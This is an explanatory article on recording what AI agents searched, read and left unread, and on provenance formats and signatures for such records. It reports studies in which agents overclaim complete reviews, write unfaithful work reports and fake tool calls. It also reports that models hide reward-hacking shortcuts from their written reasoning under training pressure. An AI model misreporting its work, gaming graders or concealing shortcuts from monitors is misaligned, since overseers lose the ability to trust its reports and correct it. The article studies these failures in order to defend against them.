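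Expert lists are an imperfect standard, however. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a language model judged only 51% of the papers cited by human authors to be at least moderately relevant, so an agent may be right to skip some of them. The Spanish plume test mostly avoids this problem, because an article either contains the phrase or doesn't.

Recall also depends on what is counted, because an agent can find every item and still leave much of the required information missing or wrong. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) asked agents to list every member of a closed set, such as a league or a television season, and fill in a table of facts about each one. One result was 92.8 out of 100 for finding the members but only 53.7 for getting whole rows right.

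### Estimating what a search missed

Benchmark averages reveal little about one particular search, so the agent needs an estimate based on its own results. One method, capture-recapture, comes from counting fish. Biologists mark a catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply this to literature searches. In an invented example, search A finds 40 relevant items and search B finds 30, with 24 in both. Search B therefore found 24 of A's 40 items, or 60%. If it also found 60% of everything relevant, its 30 items imply a total of 50:

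$$N \approx \frac{N_A N_B}{N_{AB}} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different items, or 92% of the estimated total. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. Webster and Kemp's refined formula gives about 5 missed items with a standard deviation of 3.4, so coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 97%.

The method assumes that all items are equally easy to find, and that an item found in one search is no more likely to appear in the other. Two agents that use the same search index can violate both assumptions. Suppose 100 relevant items exist but the index holds only 50. Two searches of that index could again return 40 and 30 items with 24 shared. The formula would still give 92%, although the searches had found only 46 of the 100 items. A shared ranking also inflates the figure. If both searches rank the same popular pages highly,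 they might share 28 items instead of 24. They would then have found only 42 different items, or 84% of the index, but the formula would give 98%.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) describes an early example of this error. Researchers who estimated the size of the web from six search engines in 1998 recognised that their total was a lower bound because the engines were not independent. A later reanalysis arrived at about 2.5 times their figure.

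*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested such estimates on runs where the true number of actions was known. When two logs had lost entries in the same outages, the 95% interval estimated from them contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a third source, a record of what the actions had changed, raised this to 269. These figures exclude 23 other runs, mostly because of timing faults. Bad estimates could not be recognized from their output, so a reader has to check how the sources were produced.

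Some items are hard for every searcher to find. In the Spanish plume test, the five tools found only 2 of the 11 articles that the journal *Weather* published before 2005, which the publisher supplies as scanned images. More text searches would not reveal how many such articles exist. The estimated number of missing articles also depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes one systematic review for which one model gave an estimate of 82 and another gave 127. The record should therefore give the two counts, their overlap and the index each search used, so that readers can judge the estimate.

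Capture-recapture also gives no estimate for a claim like "no open recall", because if both searches find no recalls, the formula divides zero by zero. The agents could instead count pages about the pump's safety, but that would measure how much of that discussion they had found, not whether they had missed a recall notice.

Sampling makes fewer assumptions, but it requires material that the agent has collected and not read. Lawyers use it in document review, where there may be too many files to open. In a hypothetical review, lawyers find 400 relevant documents and leave 10,000 unread. They then read a random 300 of the unread documents and find 3 relevant ones, or 1%. That implies about 100 missed documents in total, and recall of 400/500, or 80%. Because the estimate is based on only 3 documents, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 20 to 290 missed documents, which puts recall between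 58% and 95%. Even finding none in the sample would not prove that the search was complete, since 100 missed documents would still be barely plausible.

The result is valid only if the sample is random and the reader can recognise a relevant document. Even then, it applies only to the set the sample was drawn from, which excludes any page that no query returned.

### Deciding when to stop, and reporting the search

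People who write systematic reviews, which aim to find every study on a question, face the same problem and now often use AI to screen records. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes four workflows that all excluded the same 209 of 1,131 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of the 209. Inspection showed that 11 were clearly irrelevant, but the other 2 deserved a full reading. Agreement among the four workflows had not guaranteed that the excluded records contained no relevant studies.

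*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on agents, shows how to report such checks candidly. Its search found 145 of 146 eligible studies that were already known, but the search terms had been developed with the help of studies that earlier searches missed, so the review does not present this as an independent measure of recall. A random recheck of 50 unselected records found nothing eligible. The review says this does not establish perfect recall. Finding 0 out of 50 is compatible with up to about 6% of the unselected records being eligible.

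An agent usually stops when it judges that it has enough. A stopping rule replaces that judgement with a condition set in advance. *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web–Knowledge–Web Pipeline* (2026) proposes ending a search for companies once it has found, for example, more than 85% of the estimated total in two successive rounds, or once a new round adds very few names. The total comes from Chao's estimator, which compares $f_1$, the number of items found in exactly one source, with $f_2$, the number found in exactly two:

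$$\text{missed} \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Chao's estimator uses the number of items found in exactly one source and in exactly two to estimate how many the search missed. If 12 companies appear in one source and 9 in two (invented figures), about 8 more probably appear in none. Many companies found only once suggest that many remain unfound. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies the estimator to document review. The estimate is unreliable when sources copy one another, because a company copied from one directory to the next looks like an independent second finding. An agent may also stop finding new results only because it has exhausted its query. The record should name the rule that ended the search, or state that the agent stopped without one.

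Systematic reviewers also have a standard for describing searches, *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021). Its checklist includes the full search strategy for each database, any limits applied and the search dates, all of which fit naturally into a machine-readable record. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews by involving librarians and information specialists*, the plan for a clinical-style trial of peer review, treats four of the checklist items as essential for database searches. Assessors answer yes or no to each, and a search passes only if all four are present. A program could make the same check on an agent's record. This would show that someone could repeat the search, though a repeatable search can still be a poor one.

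### A number, a list of gaps or "unknown"

A percentage is appropriate when the total is known or someone has sampled the unread material. It needs its unit and method beside it, because 92% could be a count from a register or an estimate from two searches of one index, which may be badly inflated.

A list of known gaps is often more useful to a downstream agent than a percentage, because the agent can open page 5 of the register but can't do anything with "67%" alone. The list can only include gaps that someone noticed, so an empty list should not count as evidence of full coverage.

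When an agent has neither a total nor a sample for estimating coverage, it should enter "unknown" and give the reason. Requiring a figure anyway can cause problems, because agents sometimes falsely claim full coverage and a strict threshold can block sound conclusions along with weak ones.

A single record may need all three. For the pump it could read as follows, with the sort order and the refused page added as further invented details:

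```yaml
completeness:
  register:
    examined: 80 entries
    expected: 120 entries (total shown for this query)
    known_gaps: pages 5-6 not opened; oldest entries first
  web:
    examined: 3 pages
    expected: unknown (no total; one search index used)
    known_gaps: maker's recall page refused the request
  stopped_because: agent judged the evidence sufficient
```

Two more page requests would complete the register. The web entry would remain "unknown" however many pages the agent read from the same index.

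## Who should write the record, the agent or its runtime

The search agent could have supplied the figure "80 of 120 entries" in the invented pump record, which would make it a self-report, an agent's own account of what it did. The runtime, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, could also have supplied it. A runtime can keep an execution log of everything the agent read, called and received, and can calculate many fields from it. A third option is a separate checker, either an ordinary program or another model, that compares the agent's finished output with the log.

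The runtime can record the facts of the search because it sends each query and receives each reply. It can log the exact wording, the time and the address, compute the content hash, and note which model, prompt and tool it loaded. It can also measure how much of each reply reached the model after any cuts. But the log does not show which passage supports a claim or what the agent assumed.

The agent can fill in all of these fields, and for some it is the only possible source, such as which of two readings of an unclear question it adopted. A checker can link claims to passages without relying on the agent's word, but it can use only what the log preserved. Which source should fill in each field depends mostly on how accurate each source is, and several research groups measured this in 2026.

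### How accurately agents report their coverage

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents admit to leaving files unread. In each of the five scenarios in their test, OverclaimBench, the agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. Three scenarios concern code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether to release payments software (221 files). The other two use text, with 240 files of mathematical proofs in one and 519 documents from a software team's backlog in the other. The files in each scenario fit within the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so lack of room does not explain an unread file. The prompts asked agents to say how they had scoped the review and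 did not pressure them to hide anything.

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each of the 12 models attempted every scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code-review scenarios. This left 1,140 runs.

To score coverage, a program listed every line that appeared in only one of a scenario's files. It counted a file as touched if at least one of that file's unique lines appeared in a tool result that the model received, whether the agent opened the file, found the line through a search or had a subagent read it. Seeing the file's name was not enough. The rule is lenient because a single line earns credit for the whole file.

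Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A judge model then compared each final report with the list of touched files. In 409 of the incomplete runs, the report claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Misleading reports made up 80.4% of those from incomplete runs, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Only the remaining 152 reports disclosed that the review was incomplete, although doing so required no extra reading.

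Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their readers. The false claim itself probably did not cause the misses, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and only 1.8% of the rest.

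A completeness field taken from the log would have exposed these gaps, but it can still overstate how much an agent checked. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. An agent can also read a line without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one flawed proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and reported that it had checked every line.

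### What changes when agents delegate

Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six of the models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half. Requiring subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%.

Among the reviews that remained incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so reports on delegated reviews rarely revealed the gaps. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already misleading in nearly every incomplete run. The percentages imply that the total number of misleading reviews still fell from about 276 to 183, so users were better off overall with delegation.

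One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the main agent sees only its subagents' summaries and cannot tell what they skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A runtime can avoid relying on those summaries, as the researchers' software did, by collecting all the subagents' logs, combining them with the main agent's log and counting each file once.

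The five scenarios demand unusually thorough reading, and Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates may not apply to other tasks. The scoring method is easier to reuse. In the pump example, each register entry has its own number, so the runtime could count how many entries appeared in the results the search agent received and get 80 without asking the agent.

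### What reports omit and overstate

Agents' reports on everyday work show related problems. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the agent's final message with the log in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

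Much of this omission is inevitable, because a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report gives little warning of trouble.

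Another finding matters more for records that agents write themselves. In the 2,327 sessions where the agent had also stated a plan, its report tended to match the log when it followed the plan. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan. The comparison is coarse, because it sorts actions into only six broad types and most reports contain few claims. But it suggests a risk for the search fields. An agent that planned to read six pages and stopped after four might report reading all six.

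In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from the same collection by hand and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established.

Yang and colleagues separately classified the errors in 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of the claims, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. The rest misreported an observation, credited a result to the wrong thing or gave a faulty technical explanation, and some claims fell into more than one category. Because users had challenged all of these claims, the proportions may differ for errors that nobody noticed.

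Many of the false claims came from agents that had done real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version. Another reported "All clean" after filtering a code-checking program's output down to one line. That line showed that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, but not whether it had found any problems. A third agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

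A log of successful commands would not reveal any of these errors unless someone compared what each claim covers with what the command tested. Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim name the version it concerns, the test conditions, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. The plugin report could then have given the test result and said that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

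### How well a separate checker works

A program can search an agent's files for a reported number, but a match does not prove that the number came from the right source. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers that nine AI agents had written on 15 research problems, together with the files from each agent's experiments. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand, of which 211 were reported results rather than settings or extraction errors. The right source supported 158 of these. Of the other 53, 6 were missing from the files and 47 were there but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or statistic. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers had a wrong source.

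One paper reported a standard deviation as the error itself. Another reported 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but the matching figure in the files was the duration of a step in seconds. A program that checked only whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a stricter program. It finds values in the result files that round to the reported number, then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each value. It also tests up to ten slightly altered numbers in the same sentence. The program certifies the original number only if the wording matches well enough and none of the altered numbers scores as high. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because a result file contained 0.87487 under a matching label. It did not certify a result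 of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files, because the best match was a configuration setting.

Human labels agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications. But the program missed many traceable numbers, including 19 of the 31 results it did not certify in the papers held back for a final test. A record should therefore never list an uncertified result as false. A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. On results not used for tuning, the program and the model agreed on 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable.

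Claims in prose require a checker that can judge meaning. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the log that preceded it, and instructions based on the types of error they had found. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.7%. The researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the model, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

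Other checkers do much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether the log supported a claim, but only 56% of the 99 verdicts they checked matched hand coding. The model accepted 37 claims that the human coder rejected and rejected 7 that the coder accepted, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A developer who adds a checker to a chain should check its verdicts by hand on that chain's records, especially when it accepts a claim.

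### Why reasoning and citations may not show what produced an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text is an unreliable source for the "used" field because it can omit what influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints that pointed to wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the study, reports that the hints swayed the models, which frequently left them out of their written reasoning. In those cases, a "used" field based on that reasoning would have omitted a cause of the error.

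The problem seems to depend on how much work the model must do. In a replication by Arav Dhoot covering 11 models from 6 families, the models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but they rarely followed hints that required computation. This is encouraging for long calculations, where the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. The pattern also suggests that models may use sources without acknowledging them, because copying a conclusion from a web page takes hardly any computation, but Dhoot did not test that case.

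Citations raise a similar difficulty when an agent adds them after drafting its answer, because it then looks for passages that fit sentences it has already written. Such a passage may support the sentence, but it does not show where the sentence came from. Suppose the analysis agent in the pump example bases "no open recall" on the dealer's notice and afterwards cites the official register. The log shows that the search agent retrieved both. A downstream agent would take the register to be the basis of the conclusion, when the basis was a notice from a dealer with a financial interest in selling the pumps.

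Rerunning the agent without each source in turn would show which sources influenced it, but this would take a lot of compute, so for most claims the record should just name the passage that supports the claim. The record should treat any statement that a source influenced the agent as a self-report unless someone has tested it by rerunning the task.

### The risk of rewarding a good-looking record

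Developers could train agents to write better records, but training can also teach an agent to write whatever scores well. If the scoring system rewards high coverage and has no access to the log, an agent can get the same score with less work by entering "120 of 120" without reading the last two pages.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. To reduce such claims, OpenAI later included impossible tasks in training and rewarded models for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, though this figure alone does not show whether the training helped. Smyth and colleagues also consider a second cause: if training tasks are so easy that models always finish them, training never distinguishes doing the work from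 saying it is done.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a more direct example. Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. During training, terms associated with reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with such shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

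Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic has repeatedly put such pressure on written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) by accident. Redwood Research warns that later models could partly inherit the habit of not mentioning shortcuts if developers use text from the affected models to start their training.

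Evidence records are subject to the same pressure. If developers penalise agents for admitting gaps, agents may admit fewer gaps without leaving fewer. One safeguard is to score the work and the record separately. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring system on three reports of the same work: one accurate, one overstated and one overly cautious. All three should get the same score for the work, but the accurate report should get the highest score for reporting. The cautious report matters because an agent could avoid every false claim by claiming almost nothing.

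The reporting score should come from comparing the agent's report with the log wherever possible. Using a checker's verdict as the reward is riskier because training may teach the agent to exploit the checker's mistakes. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated tool replies learned to insert assurances of success, and its scores from a judge model rose without any gain in accuracy.

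Even a log is useful only if the agent cannot write to it. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues report that the agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and that at least 96 of about 1,300 contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The runtime should therefore record each call while executing it, keep the log where the agent's tools cannot reach it, and protect it from later alteration.

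### A division of labour by field

The runtime should supply every field that it can log or calculate by a fixed rule. The agent should supply what only it can state, and a checker should handle judgements about how claims relate to sources. Each entry then needs a label for its origin:

- **Logged:** the runtime recorded the entry or calculated it from the log.
- **Inferred:** a checker judged it from the output, the sources and the log.
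- **Self-reported:** the agent stated it, and nothing independent has confirmed it.

| Field | Who supplies it | Origin label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text of the claim | Runtime copies it from the output | Logged |
| Type of claim and kind of inference | Checker; runtime for a calculation done by a tool | Inferred; logged for the calculation |
| Query, retrieval time, address, content hash, cached or fresh copy | Runtime | Logged |
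| Model, prompt and tool versions | Runtime | Logged |
| Edition of a document or index | Runtime if the source gives it in a fixed field; otherwise checker | Logged or inferred |
| Items examined | Runtime, from text that reached the model | Logged |
| Items expected | Runtime copies a stated total; otherwise checker estimates it | Logged or inferred |
| Passage that supports the claim | Agent proposes it; checker tests it | Self-reported, then inferred if it passes |
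| Source lineage | Checker compares the sources | Inferred |
| Assumptions, match rule, contrary evidence considered | Agent | Self-reported |
| Reason for stopping | Runtime if the agent hit a limit; otherwise agent | Logged or self-reported |

An inferred entry should also name the checker and its version, because checkers vary widely in accuracy. An entry marked "logged" can still be false, because if the register displays the wrong total, the runtime will copy it into the record.

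When the agent and the runtime disagree, the record should keep both values. If the search agent reports reading all 120 entries but the runtime's log shows 80, a downstream agent that sees both numbers has reason to be more suspicious of the other self-reported fields. Overwriting the agent's figure would correct the count but remove the evidence that the agent misreported it.

Part of the invented pump record could then look like this:

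```yaml
examined:
  value: 80 entries
  origin: logged
expected:
  value: 120 entries (total shown by the register)
  origin: logged
source_lineage:
  value: three web pages derive from one dealer's notice
  origin: inferred
  checker: lineage-check 1.4
assumptions:
  value: entries 81-120 do not name the pump
  origin: self-reported
stopped_because:
  value: agent judged the evidence sufficient
  origin: self-reported
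```

The labels can change from one search to the next. If the register supplied its entries as scanned images, the runtime might be unable to match their text and could log only which pages it had delivered. The agent would then have to supply any count of entries, and the label on that count would change to "self-reported".

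## Formats and signatures

A program can use the pump record only if it interprets the field names correctly. Developers at the company that runs the chain chose the name `expected` for a count of register entries, so their software handles it correctly. Software written elsewhere might treat it as a number of pages or skip it. A shared format defines field names and their meanings in advance. Readers outside the company also need a way to check who wrote the record and whether anyone has changed it since.

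### PROV and PROV-AGENT

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, its general standard for describing how data came about, in 2013. A PROV description is a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a document. An activity is something that happens, such as a search. An agent is whoever bears responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a program, so PROV uses the word more broadly than AI developers do. Named relations join the nodes. Here is the invented pump chain as a PROV graph, with one relation per line:

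```text
search          used               register copy, edition 2026-09-05
search          used               web pages A, B and C
pages A, B, C   wasDerivedFrom     dealer's notice
search          wasAssociatedWith  search agent
summary         wasGeneratedBy     search
analysis        used               summary
analysis        wasAssociatedWith  analysis agent
conclusion      wasGeneratedBy     analysis
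drafting        used               conclusion
drafting        wasAssociatedWith  drafting agent
report          wasGeneratedBy     drafting
```

The relations point backwards in time. A program that starts at the report and follows them reaches the conclusion, the summary, the old register copy and finally the dealer's notice. If the notice turns out to be wrong, the program can follow the relations forwards to find everything that depended on it.

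PROV itself has no terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It defines an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and tool runs and model calls as types of activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model with its settings, and generates a response that the graph attributes to the agent. In the pump example, a reader could trace the conclusion through the graph to the exact prompt behind it.

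Souza and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, an agent chooses control settings from simulation scores, and its choice feeds into the decision about the next layer, so one error can affect many layers. An engineer can trace a bad layer back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data. This project was the only evaluation, and its live link between sensors and simulation was unfinished. The software, Flowcept, recorded only the agent's name and identifier, although the model also allows version numbers. According to Flowcept's *Data Schemas* documentation, the whole graph fits into two types of record, one for a workflow and one for each task within it.

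The pump graph has no line from the search to entries 81–120. The agent may have skipped them, or whoever built the graph may not have recorded that it read them. PROV lets a developer attach the counts to the search as extra attributes but has no standard name for them.

### Formats designed for agents

Several newer formats come from software security. in-toto, a framework for checking how software was built, defines a signed statement with a subject, identified by a hash, and a "predicate", which holds the signer's claims about the subject. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) uses such statements to link a code change to the agent sessions that produced it. The statement names the models, the tools, the documents supplied as context and an accountable owner, and gives the location and hash of each session's log. It can list both the model requested and the model that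 answered, which may differ.

For a research chain, the subject could be the finished report. A simplified statement for the pump might look like this (real ones use JSON and web addresses as type names):

```yaml
type: in-toto Statement v1
subject:
  - name: pump-report.txt
    digest: sha256:41d0...
predicateType: evidence-record v1
predicate:
  claim: There is no open safety recall for pump P-100.
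  examined: 80 entries
  expected: 120 entries
  execution_log:
    location: search-agent/run-17
    digest: sha256:a90b...
```

The two counts are additions to Kainan and Hershman's predicate, which has no field for what an agent left unread. A reader would usually have to look in the logs to find out which pages the agent opened. Kainan and Hershman, who both work at the software company JFrog, describe the components of a system but do not report one in operation.

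OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use for monitoring, records a run as a trace made up of spans. Each span covers one operation and has a start time, an end time, its own identifier, its parent span's identifier and free-form attributes. Traces are good for reconstructing the order of events, but they are weaker evidence because operators often keep only a sample of them to save storage and the standard data has no signature.

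In TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), the agent runs in a protected area of a processor, and the processor signs a hash of the software loaded there. *TRACE v0.1* (2026) combines this signed hash with the model's version, the policy in force, the sensitivity of the data, a hash of the tool transcript and the number of tool calls. It is unrelated to Chang and Chang's reasoning format of the same name. According to *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026), the security company OPAQUE developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation now governs it, and the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work. Kainan and Hershman describe the later version 0.2 as a draft awaiting ratification.

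TRACE's fields can show which software ran under which policy, and they let someone who holds the transcript prove that it is the original. They don't fully support the view of OPAQUE's chief executive, reported by Poireault, that general adoption of TRACE would let people limit agents' actions and prove afterwards how the agents had behaved. A record of the pump search might show that the agent made five tool calls, but not that it left two pages of the register unopened.

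### The Internet-Drafts and NISO's pilot

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an individual Internet-Draft, which is a proposal and not a standard, even if its header says "Standards Track". It expires after six months unless it is revised. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session towards forming a working group on auditing agents, but the request was marked "Declined" on 6 July 2026.

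*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for logs. Version 01, dated 31 August, has entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. A tool call must include the tool's name and its input, so the record would hold the pump query exactly as the agent sent it. The time of the call is optional. A separate field identifies the software that made the record, which helps a reader distinguish a runtime's log from an agent's self-report. The format has no field for whether a record is complete, but it accepts additional fields.

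In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user, each agent and each outside service keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through three agents, and the user receives a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Linked records would show which agent departed from the request. In the pump example, the register's server could record which pages it delivered, and an auditor could compare this with the runtime's log. The architecture does not help if the service refuses to keep records. Version 01, dated 7 September, still uses placeholder field names, and its sample records name the service contacted but not the edition of anything retrieved.

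Krausz (2026), in *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, proposes a signed receipt containing a verdict on a claim. An optional field lists the sources consulted. The signature, the checker's calibration and the evidence each have their own expiry date, which would suit the pump, since a signature can remain valid long after a register copy is out of date. Version 01, from June, is visibly unfinished, as it defines the evidence field as a single web address but later places an expiry date inside that field.

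The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), which sets standards for publishers and libraries, is at an earlier stage. In October, NISO (2026) announced a 12-month pilot to develop a minimum set of metadata for scholarly content that AI systems retrieve. Publishers want to know when an AI system uses their articles, because readers who get an answer from it may never visit the publisher's site. Participants in a publishing initiative, also called TRACE, are paying for the pilot.

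| Format | Stage | Backers | Source fields | Version fields | Completeness field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV with PROV-AGENT | PROV: standard since 2013; PROV-AGENT: research software | W3C; researchers at Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories | Yes, as entities | Model settings; others as added attributes | No |
| Agentic Process Evidence | Specification 0.1 | JFrog | Context documents; the rest in logs | Agent software, models, tools | No |
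| OpenTelemetry traces | In wide use for monitoring | Open-source project with many corporate contributors | As added attributes | Software and model; others as added attributes | No |
| TRACE (runtime evidence) | 0.1 published; 0.2 in draft | Linux Foundation, OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others | No | Model, policy, loaded software | No |
| Agent conversation records | Individual Internet-Draft | Its three authors | Inside tool calls and results | Model; agent software optional | No |
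| Audit architecture | Individual Internet-Draft | Authors at Ericsson and Fraunhofer | Service contacted | No | No |
| Verification receipts | Individual Internet-Draft | Its author | Optional list | Decision rules, not sources | No |
| NISO metadata model | Pilot announced | NISO, with publishers and tool developers | Planned | No field list yet | No field list yet |

A small project, limecloud's *Agent Evidence*, addresses the gap in the last column. Its aims include standardising completeness status, omissions and freshness. Developers who prefer a more established format have to add these fields themselves. An in-toto statement is probably the easiest place to add them, because its predicate can hold anything and tools for signing it already exist. Other people's software will ignore the added fields until several developers agree on their names.

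The protocols that carry messages to and from agents can also carry such a record. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Under their 2025 specifications, an MCP tool can return structured data alongside its text and attach metadata in a `_meta` field, and A2A messages and outputs can contain structured data and a free-form metadata field. With either protocol, a sender could include the whole pump record, but neither requires the sender to state how much of a search it completed.

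### What hashes, signatures and timestamps prove

When the runtime finishes the pump record, it writes the record in a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, and then computes its hash. Without the canonical form, two copies that differ only in spacing would have different hashes. A reader can use the hash to detect a later change from "80 entries" to "120 entries" only if they obtained the original hash by another route, because whoever changed the record could replace the hash too.

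A signature removes the need for that other route. The runtime's operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The runtime uses the private key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this content. The reader must also know who held the key at the time of signing. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, therefore expect organisations to keep dated records of who held each key and when it was replaced or revoked.

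Separate signatures do not reveal a missing record. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, another individual Internet-Draft, links records in a hash chain, where each link depends on the one before. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end, one way to build the chain is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Editing or removing the second record in a chain of ten breaks the third link. Signatures are optional in Sharif's format, and without them a forger can edit the second record and recompute all the later links. Even a signed chain does not reveal that records were cut from its end, as Zhu and Chang showed by withholding the last of 30 receipts.

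The time in a record comes from the signer's own clock, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that a signer can backdate it. This also undermines the usual response to a stolen key, which is to reject everything signed after the theft, because the thief can write an earlier date. To prevent backdating, the runtime can send the hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. If the pump fails on 10 December and the timestamp is from 5 December (both dates invented), the record existed before the failure. But the operator could have written it weeks before 5 December, and the timestamp doesn't show whether the search took place.

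A public log can provide similar evidence for many records at once. Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype arranges them in a Merkle tree. It hashes each message $m$ to make a leaf, joins the leaves in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains:

$$\text{leaf} = H(\mathtt{00} \,\|\, H(m)), \qquad \text{parent} = H(\mathtt{01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

The prefixes 00 and 01 prevent anyone from passing off a parent as a leaf. The log's operator makes a checkpoint by signing the root, the number of records and the time. To prove that the log contains a particular record, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the reader recomputes the root. In a log of a million records, this takes about 20 hashes. The operator can also prove that a later checkpoint extends an earlier one without changing it. An outside witness can sign the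 checkpoint too.

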